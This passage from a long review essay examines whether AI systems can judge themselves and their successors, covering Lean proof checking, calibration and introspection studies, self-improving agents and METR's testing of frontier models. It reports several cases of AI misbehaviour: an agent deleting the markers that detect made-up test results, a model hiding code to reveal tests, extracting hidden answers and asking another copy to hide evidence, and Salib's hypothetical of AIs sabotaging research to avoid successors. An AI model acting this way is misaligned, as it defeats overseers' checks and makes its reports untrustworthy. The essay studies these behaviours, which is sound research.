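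Checking that majority will be slow, partly because the manuscripts are hard to read. Infobae quotes the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt, who called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, described a colleague who could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Until the arguments are checked, readers have to decide how far to trust them from the same kinds of evidence they use with a human author, such as past errors, clarity and expert opinion.

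### What a Lean proof guarantees

A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, so people must check separately whether that statement matches the intended problem and whether the accompanying paper is correct. When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily a Lean proof can differ from the written proof it is meant to formalize. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, and the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), makes it obvious, but the proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to write this proof in Lean, the model instead returned a correct one with the right factorization, which Lean accepted.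 A reader who learned only that the proof had passed Lean would wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs five, so it proves less, and it uses a different infinite series. Another of the paper's bounds has a different form and a different proof in Lean. The researchers argue that the Lean code doesn't show that the paper is correct, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

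According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is proved and only the explanation is in doubt. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers correctly but described a different method from the one it had used.

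Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because a program would have to resolve every ambiguity in the prose. No program can therefore always succeed, though people and models could still translate most ordinary papers correctly. No checker can certify every translation either, so at some point somebody has to judge what a sentence means.

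A dispute in the autumn of 2026 concerned such a judgement. OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind modern particle physics, and described this as part of another famous open problem. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code with a validation. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, OpenAI's description of the result can be misleading even if every line of the code is valid.

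### Where Gödel's limit applies

If Lean's logic is consistent, Lean cannot prove that it is. People instead trust Lean because its kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, many people have used it for years, and programmers have written independent kernels that check the same proofs. noze reports that OpenAI's ten August proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms and are ready for a second kernel to check.

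A second kernel can expose a programming error in the first but not a contradiction in the logic, because both kernels follow the same rules. To address that risk, Mario Carneiro proved in a 2019 thesis that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These are the infinite sizes that also support reflection in HOL. The question then becomes whether this set theory is consistent, and mathematicians have studied it for longer than Lean's logic. For someone who doubts the set theory too, the only reassurance is that nobody has found a contradiction in it.

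Gödel's limit hardly matters in everyday use. The kernel checks every line of a finished proof, so a user doesn't need the soundness schema to accept the theorem. Checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding it.

The limit would matter if a system tried to approve a new checker by proof alone. Suppose a model writes a faster kernel for Lean, and its owner asks for a Lean proof that the new kernel never accepts a false statement. Such a proof would imply that Lean's logic is consistent, so it can exist only if the logic is inconsistent. Lean could still prove the weaker claim that the new kernel accepts only proofs that follow Lean's rules, since this is an ordinary claim about what a program does. An owner who already trusts the rules could then trust the new kernel, but trust in the rules has to come from outside Lean.

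That limit doesn't apply to the model that proposes the proofs, because nobody relies on its judgement. Even if 99 out of 100 of its attempts were wrong, every theorem the kernel accepted would still follow from Lean's axioms. This works only because the user can state exactly what counts as success before the model starts. There is no agreed way to translate a claim such as "this successor will serve its owner well" into Lean.

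### Are these systems becoming deductive?

AI systems have quickly become better at writing formal proofs. In 2024 a specialized system used a proof checker to help it with school-level competition problems, and by the summer of 2026 general models were producing checked proofs of new theorems. Lean's public benchmark contains hard problems, most of them with known solutions, and a program verifies every submitted proof. On 1 June 2026 the leading system on the benchmark had solved 45 problems, and by 2 September a different system led with 264. The organisers add problems over time, so these figures don't measure progress on a fixed set, but a nearly sixfold increase in three months is still large.

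The libraries that new proofs can build on are growing too. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents from the company Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry, into some 16 million lines of checked Lean code. Axiom wants agents to rely on such libraries when they write software and, eventually, do science. If formal proofs become easy enough to produce, users could refuse any mathematical claim or program that comes without one. A system that acts only on such proofs would be close to the proof-based agent of the early theory, and it would face the Löbian obstacle whenever it had to approve a successor.

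The record so far supports only part of this. Some results now have to pass a more deductive test, but the share checked at publication fell as the model produced more mathematics. All ten of OpenAI's August results came with a Lean proof, compared with about 42% of those in October. The search also became less formal. AlphaProof looked for proofs in Lean, while later models argue in ordinary language for hours and translate the result afterwards.

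Someone or something must also decide when to stop searching. If a model hasn't proved a statement after three hours, the proof may be one step away or may not exist, and Lean can't determine which. OpenAI published nothing from its model on roughly nine out of ten of the 4,000 problems, and the decision to give up on a problem can only have been based on an estimate of whether more effort was worthwhile.

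Choosing what to prove is just as informal. Axiom's agents found many of their own tasks while translating the Stacks Project. Mehta reports that one of the company's Lean experts had at first tried to teach them a human sense of taste. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model also chose some of its own problems. According to Infobae, they doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of questions so specialized, or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

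## How trained systems judge themselves and their successors

A system that has to decide whether to keep working on a problem needs an estimate of its own chance of success. Researchers can test these estimates by asking a model how likely it is to succeed and then letting it try. They check calibration, which is whether the estimates match the actual success rates, and discrimination, which is whether the model gives higher probabilities to the tasks it solves than to the ones it fails. The discrimination score is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. A model that solves 30% of its tasks and predicts 30% for each is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is only 0.5.

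### What models know about their own answers

Much of the later work builds on Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic models of several sizes on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. Calibration improved with size, and the largest models were well calibrated, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse.

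The researchers also asked models to answer open questions and then to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones better than chance, although they tended to rate their own answers as plausible. They did better when shown several of their own attempts before judging one.

In another experiment, a model had to predict, before answering a question, whether it would know the answer. The researchers collected 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model on the results, counting 20 right answers as a two-thirds chance of knowing. On new trivia questions, the largest model was well calibrated and its discrimination was 0.86. Without further training, its discrimination was 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on completing stories, and its calibration on new kinds of task was often poor. Its estimates did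 change with new information. The model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when given a Wikipedia article about the one in Idaho.

These estimates might reflect only how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different texts. On questions that only the first model could answer, its estimates for itself averaged 46% and the second model's averaged 41%. On questions that only the second could answer, the averages were 41% for the first and 48% for the second. The estimates therefore partly reflected what each model itself could answer, but the difference was only about 6 percentage points.

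### Predicting success at longer tasks

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models that had only learned to continue text, and they warned that models fine-tuned for a specific purpose would be less well calibrated. Later studies tested fine-tuned models on programming tasks, some of which take many steps. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) began with 1,140 short Python tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Every model they tested overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

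They then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, and perfect choices would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model saw the results of its earlier contracts before deciding on the next.

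The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. A model that estimates a 60% chance of success will reasonably accept a contract, but if the true chance is 30%, it loses 40 cents on average. Several Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to accept fewer contracts and made more money, mostly without getting much better at telling which tasks they could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned about nothing. Even after failing half of their previous tasks, all the models predicted success more than half the time.

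Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning in these two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved a short task before giving its estimate. This makes the results less informative about models as people normally use them. A third experiment allowed reasoning on 499 longer tasks and asked for a new estimate after every step. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The researchers had no human results to compare, so they could not tell whether programmers would have judged themselves better.

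Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, repeated the test with newer models on 100 harder programming tasks. For each task, a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at several points during it, and after reading the finished code.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate three quarters of the way through | Average estimate after reading the finished code |
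|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% |

During the work, confidence fell about as much on the tasks the models went on to solve as on those they failed, so the drop did little to distinguish the two. All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work began than after the models had read the finished code, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, a model initially gave itself a 45% chance of success because it saw that the fix depended on an exact setting it might not know. After reading plausible code, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

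Asking the models to look for bugs, rather than check whether the code was correct, reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates equally for correct and incorrect code, and a simple statistical correction based on past results would have improved its calibration more. The other two models lowered their estimates more for incorrect code than for correct code, but the difference was not large enough to rule out chance.

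The most recent figures come from *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and larger models on command-line tasks. Each model read the task and estimated its chance of success before acting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 15 on a harder set. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

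Models may be overconfident about long tasks partly because small risks add up. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of going well, and one mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds only about 37% of the time. A model that rates each step as likely to succeed could easily overestimate the chance that the whole task will.

### Whether models have inside information

A model might also have information about itself that an outsider can't get by observing its behaviour. Binder and colleagues tested this by training a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. The models' answers matched their own internal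 probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that a model's advantage in predicting its own behaviour doesn't establish introspection. A model asked whether its answer to a question would begin with a vowel can work out the answer and check the first letter. This gives it an advantage over an outsider, but it has only produced the answer early, without observing the process behind it.

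The same criticism applies to an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to give different considerations randomly chosen weights when making choices. The models later reported these weights with some accuracy, in separate conversations that did not include their earlier choices. Models without the fine-tuning could not guess the weights. But the fine-tuning may have taught the models a fact about themselves along with the behaviour, as a person may know from a test result that they are colour-blind.

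In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built tests meant to separate introspection from general knowledge and from this kind of rehearsal. They report that the leading models predicted their own behaviour better than comparable models did, and they describe a mechanism inside the models that could explain how this ability arises without explicit training.

A more direct method is to change a model's internal state and test whether the model detects the change. Researchers first find the pattern of activity associated with a word, then add that pattern to the network while the model is doing something else. In the version that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) documents, the researchers tell the model that they will insert such a "thought" in half of the trials, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about. The other half are controls, so a model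 can't score well by always claiming to detect something. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports from experiments of this kind that current models have a limited form of introspection. The same paper acknowledges that it is unclear how the results carry over to ordinary use, where nobody inserts patterns.

A model trained to describe its internal states can learn to give accurate reports that don't depend on those states, but on something that usually accompanies them. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. Similarly, a person who says they are hungry because the clock shows noon is usually right, but will be wrong after a late breakfast. Because ordinary training on examples led to this kind of shortcut, Tang and colleagues altered the internal values during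 training and rewarded the model for reporting the altered values. This made its reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data.

This matters for self-trust because a successor is often an unfamiliar case. If a model has learned to report high confidence whenever its work resembles good work, its reports may be accurate for years and then fail when a new design resembles good work but is flawed.

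### Questions that refer to answers

In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) tested how language models handle statements that refer to one another in a circle. For example, Ann says that Bob and Carol are both lying, Bob says that Ann is telling the truth, and Carol says that Ann is lying. If Ann were truthful, Bob would be too, which contradicts what she said about him. So Ann is lying, Bob is lying, and Carol is telling the truth. Following the references from one statement to the next leads back to the start, so one has to try the possible combinations of who is lying and who is truthful to show that the statements are consistent.

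Bae gave four openly available models problems of this type, each with exactly one consistent solution. The models wrongly called them inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than matching problems with the same answer but no circular reference. In a smaller set of problems, the models made this mistake 23.4 percentage points less often when the self-reference could be resolved in a few steps, so self-reference alone was not the cause.

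The experiment shows that models can wrongly identify a paradox, but its statements refer to each other and not to the model's own verdict. A question such as "Will you answer no to this question?" depends on the model's own answer, and neither yes nor no can be right. Even so, an experiment could test whether the model detects this and whether its confidence in other answers falls.

### Rewriting code after a proof or after a test

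In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which works on its tasks while searching for a proof that some change to its own code would increase its expected utility. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change, and the rewritten machine continues in the same way. The change can affect any part of the code, including the proof search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody found a feasible way to build a Gödel machine before capable language-model agents appeared.

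Designs inspired by the idea have mostly dropped the proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that it is practically impossible to prove that most changes to an AI system will help. A new tool for running tests, for instance, may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Their system tries each change and measures the result. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Then it repeats these steps:

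1. Choose a parent from an archive of all working agents so far. Agents with higher scores and fewer descendants have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. Give the parent the records of its own performance on coding tasks, and have it propose one improvement.
3. Have the parent write the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well.
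5. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues keep weaker agents because a bad change sometimes leads to a good one. Two of the changes in their best agent's lineage lowered the score.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot. Among other things, the agents had learned to replace single passages instead of whole files, and to try a task several times and let a language model choose the best attempt. Progress soon slowed when the researchers had the original agent write every change. It also suffered when they kept only the latest version instead of an archive.

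The improvements carried over to another model and another benchmark. When a newer Claude model replaced the original, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best later agent solved 59.5%. An agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the starting agent.

The Polyglot results suggest that the winning agent was overrated, like the top-rated of the 100 successors in the earlier example. It scored 38% on the 50 tasks the researchers used for selection but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both.

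The system rewrites less of itself than its name suggests, because it never changes the language model and the agents can't edit the procedure that chooses parents and tests their descendants. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks gets better at improving itself, because rewriting its own code is a coding task. This assumption is reasonable for code, but a benchmark measures only some of what people want from a successor.

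### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of this in a separate experiment. Their language model sometimes wrote out a made-up test run and results instead of running the tests. They wanted the system to evolve an agent that no longer did this. The original program put special markers around every real use of a tool. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool, and the agent lost points.

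One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 with changes that partly solved the problem. Another scored 2 after only two rounds of changes, but it did so by removing the markers from the program, which its instructions forbade. The model could still make up test results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. It happened more often when the agents could read the detection code.

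Proof would not have prevented this. A Gödel machine that used the same score as its utility could, in principle, prove that removing the markers raises the score, because it does. A proof protects a machine from errors about its goal, but not from a badly defined goal.

Later systems change other parts of the loop. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent alters its own code while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools while it works on a programming problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses agents partly by how well their descendants perform, which is closer to what matters in picking a successor. Hyperagents also lets the system edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, so people checking the results can no longer rely on that procedure staying fixed.

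### How testers decide to trust a new model

People who decide whether a new commercial model is safe also rely on tests and on the record of earlier models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had concluded that small improvements on OpenAI's GPT-5 were unlikely to create a serious risk of a model automating AI research or copying itself beyond human control. METR later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be such an improvement, because nothing important had changed in its design, training incentives or access to tools. Christiano based his optimism about successors on small steps of this kind.

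METR supports such judgements with a measurement called the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours and 42 minutes.

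In June 2026 the method broke down. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts:

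| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting the attempts as successes treats cheating as equivalent to solving the task. Leaving them out removes data from several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

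METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors and would not allow fully automated AI research. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. A trend can't rule out a sudden departure from it, which a separate measurement would be meant to detect. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

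OpenAI had also monitored the model's internal use and told METR about incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, since this suggested that it would also catch something worse. But METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults. Both a well-behaved model and one that has learned to avoid detection would have a clean record, so testers can't tell them apart from the record alone. They also need access to the company's internal systems.

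A laboratory can also ask an existing model to judge a new one's work, but the two may make the same mistakes. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the GPT model rated its own code 23 percentage points higher than code from a different family of models, while Gemini preferred GPT's code to its own. When the three models predicted success or failure before the work began, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers asked them to look for bugs in the finished code, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Christiano's argument depends on independent supervisors, and models that share errors like this are not independent.

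### Self-trust as something to measure

The Darwin Gödel Machine creates successors without proof that they reason soundly, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't stop it. Its agents write the new versions, but a fixed procedure designed by people tests them and decides which to keep. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the judgement likewise came from METR and OpenAI. Neither case shows an agent that can judge for itself how far to rely on its successor.

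Christiano's argument requires an agent whose estimate of its successor is not predictably too high or too low. The programming studies measured something easier, a model's estimate of its own chances on a given task, and found that it was predictably too high. Someone who knows the record can subtract the usual error, but that doesn't help identify the tasks the model will fail. The results don't refute Christiano, because he had in mind an agent that estimates as well as a person does, and some of the models improved with experience. They do show that researchers can test his assumption, and the models tested so far did not meet it on these tasks.

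Most of these failures didn't involve diagonal sentences. The models were overconfident about ordinary code, and the agent that removed the markers exploited an ordinary weakness in a score. But a system can react to being tested, which resembles the diagonal cases. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cheated less when they couldn't see how the researchers scored them. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in. The resemblance is limited, because a diagonal sentence makes every fixed verdict wrong, while a model that recognizes a test may still do the task honestly.

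### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

The legal scholar Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a capable agent that judged its successor correctly would often decide not to create it. People worry that a more capable AI may pursue goals that conflict with theirs. Salib points out that an AI has the same reason to worry about an AI more capable than itself, even one it builds. He uses words such as "fear" as metaphors for how such a system would act.

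Suppose an AI makes paper clips and considers training a better version. If each machine earns credit only for the clips it makes, the new one is a stronger competitor for the same steel. The first machine could instead tie both to a shared measure of success. Salib argues that this would not be enough, because trained systems often learn goals that only coincided with success during training. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys, which were scarce. When researchers moved it to a setting with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

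The first paper-clip machine may therefore have learned to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting is faster and learns to value that. The successor is an improvement by the official measure but a failure by the first machine's own goals. The first machine also can't simply copy its goals into the successor, because training has spread them across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read. Exact copies would need no retraining, but if the machine wants to bend as much metal as possible *itself*, they would again be rivals. Salib considers faster hardware a safer improvement, although a mind that runs much faster might develop new priorities.

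Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger, and making a successor share its goals. Salib thinks recognizing the danger is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, while only a few can advance AI research and nobody has solved the problem of making an AI share its creator's goals. If so, an AI would understand the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it could do so safely. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

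Competition might force AIs to improve themselves anyway, as it seems to do with companies and countries. Salib answers that AIs may find it easier to cooperate, because they can show each other their code. Critch's programs are an example of how this could work. Salib adds that AIs might try to stop people from building better systems, for instance by corrupting research data.

A proof-based agent holds back from building a successor because it cannot trust the successor's reasoning, even if the two share every goal. Salib's agent may be sure that its successor will reason better, which is part of why a difference in goals would be dangerous. Solving the Löbian obstacle would therefore not persuade Salib's agent to build the successor.

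The argument is strongest for an AI that retrains itself and has settled goals of its own. It applies less well to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites only the program around its language model and leaves the model unchanged. Its agents also changed their code because people had told them to. Salib's prediction excludes systems that have no model of their own goals, and he warns that people could use such systems to advance AI. If these systems do most of the research, progress need not level off, even if a more self-aware system would have preferred that.

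Holding back also depends on good judgement. An AI may understand the general danger and still believe its own successor will be the exception, just as many people who warn about AI while building it believe their own work is the exception. The models in the programming studies were much more likely to approve work that failed than to doubt work that succeeded. The studies didn't test judgements about goals, but if the tendency extends to them, an AI could recognize every risk Salib describes and still approve a successor it should have refused.
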